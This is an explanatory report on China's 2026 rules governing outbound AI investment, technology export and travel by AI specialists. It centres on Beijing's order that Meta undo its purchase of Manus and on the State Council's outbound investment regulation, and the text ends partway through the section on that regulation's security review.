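# China's 2026 controls on AI technology, investment and experts leaving the country

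## How China controlled investment, technology and travel before 2026

In 2026 the Chinese government tightened its control over the capital, technology and staff that AI companies can move out of the country. It took five measures between April and October. Four are on the public record, and the other is known only from press reports.

News coverage tended to run the controls on investment, technology and travel together. Most readers were told roughly that new rules apply from 1 July, that AI experts now need permission to leave China, and that this came a month after Beijing ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Each part of this account has a source. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported on 1 June that the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued rules on overseas investment that ban "cross-border talent transfers in sensitive sectors without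 approval". *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) linked the same rules to the blocking of the Manus deal in April. A week before the rules appeared, Bloomberg had reported that some AI specialists at private companies must get official approval for foreign trips. Semafor's *China tightens controls on outbound investment* covered the rules, the Manus order and the travel curbs in one short item.

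The travel approvals do not come from the investment rules, however. The clause behind the phrase about talent transfers deals with controlled technology, which an investor may not carry abroad by posting engineers there. It does not make anyone ask permission to board a plane. In order of date, the five measures are:

- April 2026: China orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus.
- 26 May 2026: Bloomberg reports that certain AI specialists need approval before each trip abroad.
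- 1 June 2026: the State Council publishes its outbound investment regulation (Order No. 837), in force since 1 July.
- 31 July 2026: the State Council publishes its exit-and-entry regulation (Order No. 841), in force since 15 September.
- October 2026: China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies.

All of them build on older systems for controlling money, technology and people, which grew up separately and answer to different agencies.

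### Laws, regulations and ministry rules

Chinese rules are ranked by the body that issues them. Laws, passed by the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee, rank above administrative regulations, which the State Council issues. Rules that individual ministries write for their own fields rank below both. If a ministry rule conflicts with a State Council regulation, the regulation prevails, according to the law firm Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026).

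A rule's rank also affects the penalties it can impose. Ministries have limited power to create penalties, so their rules on outbound investment relied largely on ordering violators to correct the violation and cutting them off from preferential policies, according to *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, from the policy newsletter Geopolitechs. A State Council regulation can also impose fines and forced sales. So when the State Council took over a subject in 2026 that ministries had governed, the change mattered even where the wording stayed much the same.

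Nobody outside the government can place the reported travel approvals on this ladder, since no authority has published a text.

### Money: approval, filing and foreign exchange

A Chinese company that wants to buy or build something abroad deals with three agencies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, reviews the project, checking whether the industry or destination is sensitive and whether an offshore structure is being used to get around the rules. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) examines the investor, the ownership structure and the foreign business. The State Administration of Foreign Exchange oversees the movement of money across the border, though since 2015 commercial banks have done most of the registering. The banks screen transactions by checking whether they are genuine and who ultimately benefits. According to Geopolitechs, a deal often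 depends less on any one approval than on whether the owners, the funding and the final destination match in all three sets of filings.

These checks used to be stricter. When China had little foreign currency, the state allocated investment abroad and approved it case by case. In 2004 the State Council adopted the principle that investors should make their own decisions, take the profits and bear the risks. Reforms in 2014 replaced most approvals with filing, in which the investor submits the details and the authority records them. When the NDRC issued new measures in December 2017, Xinhua's *China releases new rules to regulate outbound investment* (2017) reported that companies in most industries would only need to file.

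"Sensitive" investments still required approval, but the two agencies defined the term differently. The NDRC's *Measures for the Administration of Overseas Investments of Enterprises* (2017) covers sensitive countries, including those at war, and sensitive industries. It names arms, cross-border water resources and news media, and adds any other industry restricted by Chinese law or policy. AI is not named. MOFCOM's *Administrative Measures on Outbound Investment* (2014) also requires approval for sensitive investments and registration for the rest, and forbids investors to export prohibited technology. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New MOFCOM Regulatory Measures on Outbound Investment* (2014), however, MOFCOM's sensitive industries include any that involve products or technologies restricted from export. This was the main link between the investment rules and the technology rules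 before 2026. It meant that an AI company could need approval for a foreign subsidiary because its technology was restricted in the technology catalogue, even though neither agency listed AI as a sensitive industry.

The NDRC's measures also covered some deals that sent no money out of China. If a Chinese company or individual invested through an overseas company they controlled, a sensitive project needed the NDRC's clearance. A non-sensitive project needed only an advance report, and only at US$300 million or more, according to XBMA's *China's NDRC Issued New Outbound Investment Rules*. The measures did not cover direct investment by individuals. Charltons point out that the approval and filing channels were built for enterprises, so individuals generally had no lawful way to invest directly abroad. The 2026 regulation is the first at State Council level to count resident individuals as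 investors.

Besides these procedures, China sorts outbound investments into encouraged, restricted and prohibited classes. The NDRC, the commerce ministry, the central bank and the foreign ministry introduced the classes in joint "guiding opinions" in August 2017 because they were worried about capital flight. In 2016 the renminbi had lost more than 6% against the dollar and foreign exchange reserves had dropped sharply, while direct investment abroad had grown by 53.7%, according to figures in JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. The restricted class reflects this worry and includes property, hotels, cinemas, sports clubs, and offshore funds with no specific industrial project. The encouraged class includes cooperation with foreign high-technology companies and research centres abroad. Gambling is prohibited, as is any investment that uses technology China bars from export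 or that may endanger national security.

In 2017, the state therefore appeared to want AI companies to open laboratories overseas, as long as no prohibited technology went with them. It was less clear how binding the categories were. Covington's *China's State Council Publishes New Guidance on Regulation of Outbound Investment* (2017) observed that the opinions neither defined the three categories clearly nor explained the consequences of falling into one.

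The system already included national security checks. An investor applying for approval of a sensitive project had to analyse its effect on national security, and the NDRC could approve only projects that posed no threat. The ban on investments that may endanger national security also covered projects that needed only filing. According to Charltons, the system had no standing security review that could examine any investment abroad and its later sale. These rules applied to Chinese investors' acquisitions abroad. A foreign company buying a Chinese business falls under the rules on foreign investment, which have a separate security review whose office is also in the NDRC. The Manus order was issued under those rules.

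The older rules still apply. Order No. 837 ranks above the ministry rules but does not repeal them, and in 2026 the NDRC published a draft revision of its own measures for public comment. Allen & Gledhill's *NDRC seeks public comments on revised Measures* lists "overall continuity" among the draft's principles.

### Technology: the export catalogue

Article 5 of the State Council's *Administrative Regulations on Technology Import and Export* (2020) allows anyone to export technology from China unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The regulations date from 2001, and the State Council has revised them three times since.

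The regulations define a technology export broadly. Article 2 covers any transfer of technology from inside China to outside it "by way of trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation". This includes selling or licensing patents, handing over trade secrets, providing technical services and transferring technology "by other means". A company can therefore export technology without making a sale or sending goods across a border, for example by contributing its know-how to a foreign subsidiary as capital. A team that helps a foreign partner run a controlled process may also be exporting technology. On a plain reading, an engineer who merely travels is not, because the definition requires a transfer.

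What the exporter must do depends on the class of the technology:

| Class | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | May not export at all |
| Restricted | Must get a licence from the commerce ministry |
| Free | Must register the contract, which is valid without registration |

Licensing a restricted technology takes two rounds of approval under the 2001 text, which is available in English from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The exporter first applies to the commerce ministry, which consults the science authorities and decides within thirty working days. If the ministry approves, it issues a letter of intent. The exporter may begin substantive negotiations and sign a contract only after receiving this letter. The exporter then submits the signed contract to the ministry with a list of the technical information involved, and the ministry has another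 fifteen working days to decide on the licence. The contract takes effect on the day the licence is issued.

These rules carried penalties long before 2026. Exporting prohibited or restricted technology without approval can lead to prosecution for smuggling, illegal business operation or divulging state secrets. In less serious cases, the ministry can confiscate the proceeds, fine the exporter up to five times that amount and revoke its licence to trade abroad.

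The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), issued jointly by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry (MOST), has 24 prohibited entries and 110 restricted ones. The prohibited entries range from rare earth refining and satellite encryption to the making of xuan paper, used for calligraphy, and the acupuncture points used for anaesthesia in cranial surgery. Separate lists cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications.

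China Justice Observer's *China Issues Guidelines on Enterprises Technology Import & Export* (2021) records that a revision in August 2020 added restrictions on AI and network security technologies to China's export control catalogue. In the 2023 version, the clearest AI items are in restricted entry 96, "information processing technology". They include speech recognition and speech synthesis for Chinese and for minority languages, AI interfaces specialised for those languages, automatic grading of exam papers, and personalised content recommendation based on user data. Much of the entry is older, including items on recognising handwritten characters and on videotex, a forerunner of the web.

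Entry 96 does not list general-purpose language models, their weights or the methods for training them. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot built for Chinese speakers falls under the item on interfaces, but that argument is much harder to make for an AI agent that works mainly in English and serves foreign customers. The controls proposed in October 2026 address newer technologies of this kind.

### People: exit bans and travel approval

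Chinese citizens with valid passports generally do not need the state's permission for a particular trip. The National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since 1 July 2013, governs travel into and out of China. Article 3 commits the state to protecting citizens' legitimate rights to leave and enter. Travellers show their documents at the border, and officers let them through unless one of the grounds in Article 12 applies.

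There are six grounds for barring someone from leaving China. Four are routine: lacking valid documents or evading inspection, being a criminal suspect or serving a sentence, being party to an unsettled civil case in which a court has forbidden departure, and being under a temporary ban after a border offence or repatriation. The other two matter most for AI specialists.

Article 12(5) applies to citizens who "may endanger national security or interests" and whom the "competent departments under the State Council" have decided to keep in the country. Suspicion alone is therefore not enough to stop someone at the border under this clause. The decision must come from a central government department, so an employer or a city police bureau cannot make it. The wording otherwise gives officials wide discretion. "May endanger" requires no offence or completed harm, and "interests" is broader than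 security. Article 12 itself sets no time limit and does not require the department to tell the person or give reasons. From 2013 onwards, the government had a legal basis for keeping a leading AI researcher in the country.

Article 12(6) adds any other circumstances laid down in laws or administrative regulations. The State Council can therefore add grounds for an exit ban by regulation, without going back to the legislature, but a ministry acting alone cannot. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the 2026 exit-and-entry regulation widens the circumstances in which citizens may face a ban, including certain violations of technology export rules. Article 12 covers only Chinese citizens. Article 28 lists the grounds for foreigners. It has no equivalent of the national security clause, but it also allows for further grounds in other laws and regulations.

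An exit ban under Article 12 prohibits a named person from leaving China, whereas travel approval requires everyone in a group to ask permission before each trip, which may well be granted. China has long required such approval for people in state service. A Bloomberg report from May 2026, republished in full by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), mentions years of restrictions on prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. State-owned enterprises commonly hold the passports of their senior executives and of Communist Party officials, and return them for approved travel.

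In their analysis of the exit-and-entry regulation, the lawyers Song and Guan (2026) distinguish employers' travel controls from exit bans. Travel approval and passport custody are internal procedures of the organisation a person works for, and they have a different legal basis from an exit ban. An official who travels without approval or fails to hand in a passport has generally broken internal disciplinary rules. Border officers enforce a ban only once a competent authority has imposed it and notified them. Another authority can still impose a ban on someone whose employer has approved the trip.

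The distinction is less clear in practice than in law. Someone whose employer holds their passport cannot present it at the border, and travellers without valid documents are the first group that Article 12 lists as barred from leaving. An employer can therefore stop a trip by keeping the passport, without any finding about national security.

Song and Guan follow the Supervision Law's definition of a public official, which generally covers civil servants, managers of state-owned enterprises and people who perform public duties in public institutions such as universities. A person's actual position and function matter more than the kind of organisation they work for. A founder or engineer at a privately owned AI company would not normally fit any of these descriptions, and Bloomberg's May reporting singled out the extension of travel restrictions to private firms as unusual.

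## Meta's purchase of Manus and the order to undo it

The first of the five measures concerned a single company. Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans a job and carries it out instead of only answering questions. People use it for work such as market research, coding and drawing up budgets. Butterfly Effect, the start-up that makes it, does not train its own language model. Crellin (2026) explains in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the agent runs on models from Western developers. Meta was therefore buying the software around the models, the people who wrote it and a fast-growing business. That made it hard to say afterwards which controlled technology, if any, had left China.

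### From Wuhan and Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, the founder and chief executive, comes from Jiangxi province and graduated from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, according to the newspaper Jiangxi Shangbao's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026). Xiao started a software company in Wuhan around 2015, followed by Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. The Beijing company's engineers developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28% of the company in early 2025. The details about both companies come from Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a study of the case by a Chinese disputes lawyer, which separates confirmed facts from press reports.

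Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. appeared in Singapore around 2023, before its product, Manus, opened to invited users in March 2025. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated Manus as the next DeepSeek, a reference to the Chinese developer whose models had alarmed American investors. In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a US$75 million funding round, and one of the firm's partners joined the company's board. Press reports valued the company at about US$500 million, a figure it never confirmed.

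In July 2025 Manus closed its offices in China, laid off employees there and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and said its annual recurring revenue had passed US$100 million.

Critics call this kind of move "Singapore-washing". Crellin writes that relocating let Manus get around both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on moving intellectual property and capital abroad. The American rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025, prohibit Americans from making some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies and require them to notify the US government of others.

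Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes how that pressure reaches a start-up. Pension funds and other large institutions worry about their exposure to China, so they press the venture capital funds that manage their money. The funds then make relocation a condition of investing. A contract may require key staff to leave China and the company to wind down its business there. It may also require the company to stop serving Chinese customers by blocking Chinese internet addresses and removing the Chinese-language interface. Some contracts make the company buy back the investors' shares if a regulator acts against it. These steps reassure Washington, but Chinese officials may see them as a coordinated removal of technology from China. Benchmark's terms with Manus are not public.

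Other companies had made the same move. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of a body that advises the US Congress, names Tabcut and Wiz.ai, which went to Singapore, and HeyGen, which went to Los Angeles. The bulletin also gives a financial motive. AI companies need a great deal of capital, and private investment in Chinese AI was stagnant in 2025 while it surged in the United States.

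### The sale and the investigation

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but The Wall Street Journal reported more than US$2 billion, and other estimates ran as high as US$3 billion. Xiao became a vice president of Meta. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests", according to Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). The deal closed before the end of the month, so it was already complete when Chinese officials began to deal with it.

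China's commerce ministry responded within ten days. On 8 January 2026 a ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, said that companies investing overseas, exporting technology or moving data across borders must follow Chinese law. The ministry would work with other departments to check the purchase against the rules on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026). Chambers, working from the ministry's record of the briefing, adds data transfer and cross-border mergers to the list. Neither list includes the foreign investment security review, the procedure that eventually ended the deal.

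In March the NDRC summoned two Manus founders, Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters (Kaur, 2026, *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*). Officials reportedly told them afterwards that they could not leave China because of a regulatory review, though they could travel within the country. Both founders were based in Singapore, and officials questioned them at the meeting about possible breaches of the rules on foreign direct investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

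The state planning agency told the two people to stay, but it is unclear whether this was legally an exit ban, and the distinction may have made little practical difference to them. All the reports rest on unnamed sources. Chambers notes that the Wall Street Journal described the instruction as guidance, not a formal ban, and on 2 April the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. A formal ban could have rested on the national security clause of the exit and entry law, but no department has published such a decision. A written ground for stopping people who break technology export rules from leaving came only in September, with the exit-and-entry regulation.

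On 27 April, the NDRC announced a one-sentence decision by its foreign investment review office prohibiting "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordering the parties to revoke the deal (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). Meta repeated its March statement that it expected an appropriate resolution and that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law", without specifying which country's law it meant.

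### How a sale in Singapore became foreign investment in China

Meta is American and Manus was Singaporean, but the Chinese office that ordered the purchase undone reviews foreign investment in China. Its powers come from the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment (*外商投资安全审查办法*), which the NDRC and the commerce ministry issued in December 2020. Article 2 covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", including purchases of a domestic enterprise's shares or assets.

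Article 4 requires investors to report to the office before they invest if they would gain actual control of a business in fields such as important information technology, internet services and "key technologies". Significant influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology counts as control, even without a majority of the shares. The office can also demand a report on its own initiative.

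A review can have three stages: 15 working days to decide whether one is needed, 30 for a general review and 60, with possible extensions, for a special review. If the office finds that an investment affects national security, it can prohibit it or attach conditions. If it prohibits an investment that has already gone through, Article 12 requires the parties to dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline, take any other necessary measures and restore the situation that existed before the investment.

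Chambers infers from the word "project" how Article 2 could apply to a company in Singapore. On this reading, the office treated the sale of the Singapore company's shares as part of a single technology project that had begun in Beijing, passed to a foreign company along with its team and ended up under Meta's control. The work done in China connects the project to Chinese territory, and the word "indirectly" extends the review to the later sale abroad. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) draws the same inference from the wording.

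This reading fits the order, but the order does not confirm it. The published sentence does not identify the companies, code, data or people that made up the project, or the danger to national security. It also does not accuse Meta of failing to report the investment. The biggest gap is the identity of the "domestic enterprise". Morgan Lewis writes that the founders dissolved the original Chinese company before the sale. If so, Meta acquired no Chinese subsidiary, and the office must have treated the purchase as an investment in China because of where the technology came from. If some Chinese company or asset remained in the group, the case is much more ordinary. Chambers concedes that the decision does not identify the precise legal link between the project's Chinese origins and the review of foreign investment.

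### The theories that the order did not use

Lawyers had expected other charges, most of them taken from the commerce ministry's list in January.

Under the export theory, Manus needed a licence if its engineers took restricted technology with them to Singapore, regardless of who later bought the company. In Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), Jason Jia of Zhong Lun Law Firm points to the agent's ability to learn users' preferences, which resembles the catalogue's restricted item on personalised recommendations. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners argues that a company without its own model can still have controlled technology, for example in how its software interprets a request, plans the work and uses other tools.

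Morgan Lewis doubts that the catalogue extends that far. The catalogue has no specific entry for AI agents, and China added the recommendation item in 2020 to cover a different kind of algorithm. A prosecutor would have had to show that specific code matched a description in the catalogue. Even if the case had succeeded, Meta would have kept Manus, because export rules let officials punish the exporter but not reverse a sale.

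Another theory concerns outbound investment. If the Beijing company contributed money, shares, technology or patents to the one in Singapore, it was investing abroad and may have needed to notify the NDRC and the commerce ministry or get their approval. The theory is plausible because the business's research moved from one company to the other. But nobody has published the contracts between the two companies, and the authorities have not found such a breach.

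*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), an analysis by Kenneth Zhou of the Beijing law firm JunHe, adds data security as a possible legal ground for the order. Manus reportedly depended on user and training data connected with China, and Chinese law restricts the transfer of "important data" abroad. That argument depends on what the data contained, which is not public either. Competition law was also available in principle, but according to O'Melveny it would have required evidence of harm to competition, a long review and a published decision with reasons.

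In the security review, officials did not have to match the technology to a list, prove harm to a market or explain their decision, and they could cancel a completed purchase. O'Melveny says this was the first time they had used the security review measures to cancel one. A transaction can threaten national security without breaking any export or investment rule, so the choice of procedure is little evidence either way about whether Manus broke one. Meta says it complied with the law, which could be true of every other rule on the ministry's list.

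The outbound investment regulation, in force since July, would now let officials treat a similar sale as a Chinese investment abroad rather than as a foreign investment in China.

### Undoing the purchase

According to the US commission's staff, full compliance would require Meta to end the purchase agreement, give up all control of Manus, recover its US$2 billion, and destroy the data, technology and documents it had acquired. China had limited means of enforcing this directly against an American company and a Singaporean one. The review measures provide for little more than a bad credit record and joint penalties from other agencies when parties fail to report an investment, give false information or break conditions.

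The government had other leverage. Although China blocks Meta's platforms, Chinese advertisers brought the company US$18 billion in 2024, according to the same staff. Morgan Lewis also cites the founders' personal and family ties in China as leverage. The founders were also in China and could not leave.

The two businesses had already begun to merge when the order came. Former Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore office, while their founders remained in China (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters). The separation started in earnest in June. Stan (2026) reports that Meta blocked Manus and its staff from its internal data systems from the start of that month. Meta also stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects and told them in a memo to move existing work to Meta's systems.

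Meta needed a buyer for its Manus shares. On 11 June Stan reported that the founders were trying to raise US$1 billion for a buyback. Eight days later The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reported a plan for a US$2 billion buyback involving three early investors: the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund, and the Chinese internet company Tencent. Jiangxi Shangbao also describes a plan to buy the shares at the original price. If the three investors had sold their stakes to Meta in December, as Meta's statement about Chinese ownership implies, they would in effect have been returning money they had received about six months earlier. Neither the amount Meta got back nor the amount each investor paid has been publicly confirmed.

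On 11 August Manus told users that it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December, the day Meta's purchase was announced. Those affected had until 23 August to back up their data and could restore it later. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) quotes Manus's explanation that it had "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". The notice did not name the requirements or the places.

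Deleting files and selling shares cannot remove what people have learned. Meta's engineers had months to study how Manus worked. The US commission's staff note that Manus's team may also have gained technical knowledge from Meta. If so, the order sent some American know-how back with a company that was about to start hiring in Beijing. Article 12 does not explain how to restore the earlier situation when knowledge cannot be taken back.

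On 1 September, Manus announced its return to independent operation under its original founding team, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported. On 8 October its parent, Butterfly Effect, said it had raised more than US$500 million. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Benchmark is not among the investors named.

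Manus therefore belongs to Butterfly Effect again, with Chinese investors prominent among its backers. The exact shareholdings are not public. The company's October valuation is not public either, although earlier reports gave a target of US$4 billion, about twice what Meta had agreed to pay, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

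Part of the business has also returned to China. In June the company was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated there, though no later report confirms that it did. In October, 15 months after closing its Chinese offices, it was building a product team for the Chinese market, working with Chinese model developers and advertising 17 jobs, all in Beijing.

As of December 2026, it is not known whether the founders, Xiao and Ji, can travel abroad. On 17 August the Portuguese broadcaster RTP, citing the Financial Times, reported that Beijing planned to lift their travel ban now that the company had cancelled the sale (*Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, 2026). There is no public confirmation that officials have lifted it.

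### Protecting technology or controlling a foreign company

Supporters of the order see it as lawful protection of technology developed in China. Chambers argues that founders can build a product with Chinese engineers, data, infrastructure and cheap electricity, then change the company's legal structure and sell it to a large American company. If that became routine, China's most promising AI work would pass to foreign owners just as it took shape. Morgan Lewis identifies a similar concern about research supported by public money and universities. It adds that a successful sale would have shown other companies how to avoid the security review.

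Kenneth Zhou argues that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business, including where its technology, staff and data came from, rather than the address of its holding company. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account belonging to China's state broadcaster, defended the decision in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*, but called it unusual in both timing and force.

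The opposing view is that China retroactively claimed control over a foreign company. Manus had moved its headquarters and core team, and its buyer had already paid. O'Melveny sees the order as a sign of "a new and aggressive willingness to intervene" in deals over strategic technology. Chambers is broadly sympathetic to the decision but accepts that nobody can say in advance how strong a connection to China must be before the office may act.

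The complaint about retroactivity is weaker than it appears. The review measures took effect in January 2021, more than a year before Xiao's Beijing company existed, and have covered completed investments from the start. They also allow parties to consult the office before reporting a deal. The United States claims a similar power over completed deals, and in 2020 it ordered ByteDance, the Chinese-founded owner of TikTok, to divest assets connected with a 2017 acquisition.

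The objection that Manus was a foreign company is harder to answer. In the TikTok case, ByteDance had bought an American business with American users and continuing operations in the United States. Manus had left China, and the Chinese authorities did not say in the order what remained there for a foreigner to invest in. The two governments also explained their decisions very differently. American officials and legislators set out their reasons, and TikTok challenged a later divestiture law up to the Supreme Court, where it lost. A Chinese security review decision is final under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, so Meta could not ask a court or a higher authority to reconsider it.

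Chambers replies that the process allows for discussion before a prohibition, and that the order probably followed failed talks. This may well be right, but Chambers infers it from the rules, and the government has not said whether any talks took place. China had a legal power that could plausibly cover the sale, but it has not shown publicly that the sale met the conditions for using that power.

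For companies with Chinese founders, moving abroad may now satisfy neither Beijing nor Washington. Before April, a start-up that had moved could argue to American regulators that it was no longer Chinese. Morgan Lewis warns that the order weakens this argument, because Washington can now cite Beijing's claim of authority over such companies. According to the US commission's staff, Beijing has also ordered the AI company MiroMind not to relocate and has issued similar warnings to the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun.

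## The outbound investment regulation in force since 1 July 2026

Order No. 837 would let officials treat a sale like that of Manus as a Chinese investment abroad. The regulation applies to every industry and does not mention AI. Much of it is about helping investors, for example with insurance, consular protection and warnings about dangerous countries. The parts that matter most for AI companies are a broad definition of who counts as investing abroad, a ban on taking controlled technology abroad as part of an investment, and a new security review.

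Article 13 applies to investors and concerns the transfer of technology. Some news reports mistook it for a rule requiring AI experts to get permission to leave China, but no article of the regulation requires this.

### Who invests, and what counts as investment

Article 2 of the State Council's text covers investors inside China, whether companies, other organisations or resident individuals. It does not mention nationality or ownership. Charltons point out that a foreign-owned company established in China counts as a Chinese investor, so the rules also bind the Beijing subsidiary of an American firm.

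The regulation does not define a resident. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) warns that it may apply to founders who are not Chinese citizens if their start-up has substantial assets or operations in China. They can hardly run such a company entirely from abroad, and even temporary stays in China may be enough to bring them under the rules. *当对外投资监管延伸至个人* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concludes that the regulation may also cover the Singapore companies and assets of Chinese passport holders who have lived there for years, some of them as permanent residents, although someone settled in Singapore is not obviously a resident of China. If both firms are right, few founders with Chinese ties are clearly outside the rules.

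Article 2 defines investing abroad as contributing assets or equity, or providing finance or guarantees, and thereby directly or indirectly gaining ownership, control, management rights or another interest in a foreign business or asset. For example, a founder who transfers software to a new Singapore company in return for shares is investing abroad. On a plain reading, the definition does not cover an engineer who takes a salaried job at a London laboratory, because the engineer contributes no assets and receives no stake.

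Article 33 extends the definition to the reinvestment of assets that an investor already holds abroad and to purchases on foreign financial markets. Under Article 32, officials also use the regulation as a reference for investments in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. This affects many technology companies, since Hong Kong is the main route for mainland investment abroad, according to Charltons.

Article 33 of the regulation leaves the detailed rules for individuals to the NDRC and the commerce ministry, which had issued none when the regulation appeared. Until they did, residents who wanted to hold a foreign company directly had essentially one lawful route, a 2014 foreign exchange circular that lets founders register an offshore company to raise money abroad and invest it back in China. According to Han Kun's longer commentary, *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读* (2026), the regulation's prohibitions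 nevertheless applied to individuals from 1 July. A founder could therefore be bound by the rules on technology and security but have no way to file the investment.

### Article 13: technology that travels with staff

Article 13 forbids investors, when investing abroad, to export or use technology that China prohibits from export. They need permission to export or use restricted technology. The same limits apply to goods, services and related data. The article also forbids moving such technology indirectly by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work abroad, or providing technical guidance or arranging training across the border.

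Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to send six engineers to its Singapore subsidiary to rebuild its recommendation system. If the system matches the restricted item on personalised recommendations in the export catalogue, the company needs a licence from the commerce ministry before the engineers pass the technology on. The licence is for the technology, so the engineers do not have to apply for one. If the system is not on a control list, Article 13 does not restrict the posting.

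Han Kun also reads Article 13 as creating no new licence or approval. In its view, the article stops investors from using overseas projects to get around existing duties under the laws on export control, foreign trade and data. The firm stresses that the article does not ban cross-border technical support in general, because any restriction depends on whether the technology is on a list.

Lawyers differ on how much of this is new. Mayer Brown writes that some investors had thought it unclear whether the rules covered sending staff or holding training courses abroad, and that Article 13 removes the doubt. Morrison Foerster's *China's ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) agrees, noting that officials had concentrated on formal licences, sales of patents and deliveries of source code. But the older regulations on technology exports already covered such technical services. According to Han Kun, those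 regulations were built around contracts, so they applied in theory, but seldom in practice, to a parent company that helped its own subsidiary without a contract or payment. A revised Foreign Trade Law had also widened the government's reach from 1 March 2026. Article 13 therefore seems to have made an existing duty explicit and easier to enforce.

Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) compares Article 13 to the American concept of a "deemed export", but the resemblance is loose. Under the American rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, whereas Article 13 applies only when the technology reaches another country.

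Law firms disagree about whether Article 13 covers deals in which nobody buys a stake. Freshfields holds that it covers a pure licensing agreement if the Chinese side sends engineers and the technology is controlled, and Morgan Lewis (2026) agrees. Han Kun reads the article as applying only where there is outbound investment. The Chinese text supports Han Kun's reading because its opening words limit the article to investors who are carrying out outbound investment. The English translation by Geopolitechs omits those words, which makes the ban look broader than it is. The dispute has limited practical effect because a licensing deal of this kind needs permission under the ordinary technology export rules anyway.

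The hardest part for AI companies is recognising what counts as a transfer. Another Han Kun briefing, by Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lists questions to settle before investing abroad. Do the company's models, algorithms, source code or technical documents contain controlled technology? Can overseas teams log in to its systems in China or access its model parameters? Does running a model on foreign servers count as exporting data or a technical service? Could tailoring a model for a foreign customer, or training the customer's staff, require a licence? A company can therefore breach Article 13 without sending any engineers abroad, for instance by giving a foreign team access to a code repository.

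Article 14 is the only article that deals with controls on people leaving China, and it imposes no new duties. It refers investors to other laws on subjects including data transfers, foreign exchange, tax, and the "entry and exit of personnel". An engineer's right to travel therefore still depends on the exit and entry law and its regulations.

### How reports turned it into a rule about talent

The misunderstanding began on the day the regulation was published. A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarised the rule as a ban on talent transfers, but Article 13, which the report quotes a little further down, bars investors from transferring technology, goods, services and data. The summary also referred to "sensitive sectors", a term that does not appear in Article 13.

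Another version, Reuters' *China toughens rules on outbound investment after Meta Manus contention*, correctly describes a bar on "indirect transfers" through the deployment of technical staff and similar arrangements. But the looser wording spread. The Nation, a Thai newspaper, reported that companies in sensitive industries may not transfer technical staff across borders without approval, although it later mentioned technology transfer.

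The Reuters versions also differ on Manus. The Jerusalem Post's version says the Chinese authorities found a breach of "outbound investment laws", which would make the new regulation look like a direct follow-up to that case. The Financial Express's version says "foreign investment laws", which is closer to the official decision, which prohibited a foreign investment in China.

The timing added to the confusion, because Bloomberg's report on the travel approvals was less than a week old. heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* connected those approvals with Manus, whose founders had been kept in China by officials. Readers who saw "AI", "talent" and "approval" in both stories could easily mistake the regulation for the legal basis of the travel approvals.

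### Security review of investments and later sales

Article 15 sets up a security review of outbound investment, the counterpart of the inbound review that ended the Manus sale. The NDRC, the commerce ministry and other departments examine overseas investments that affect or may affect national security, and the transfer or disposal of assets and rights connected with those investments. The organisations and people involved must cooperate and obey the decision.

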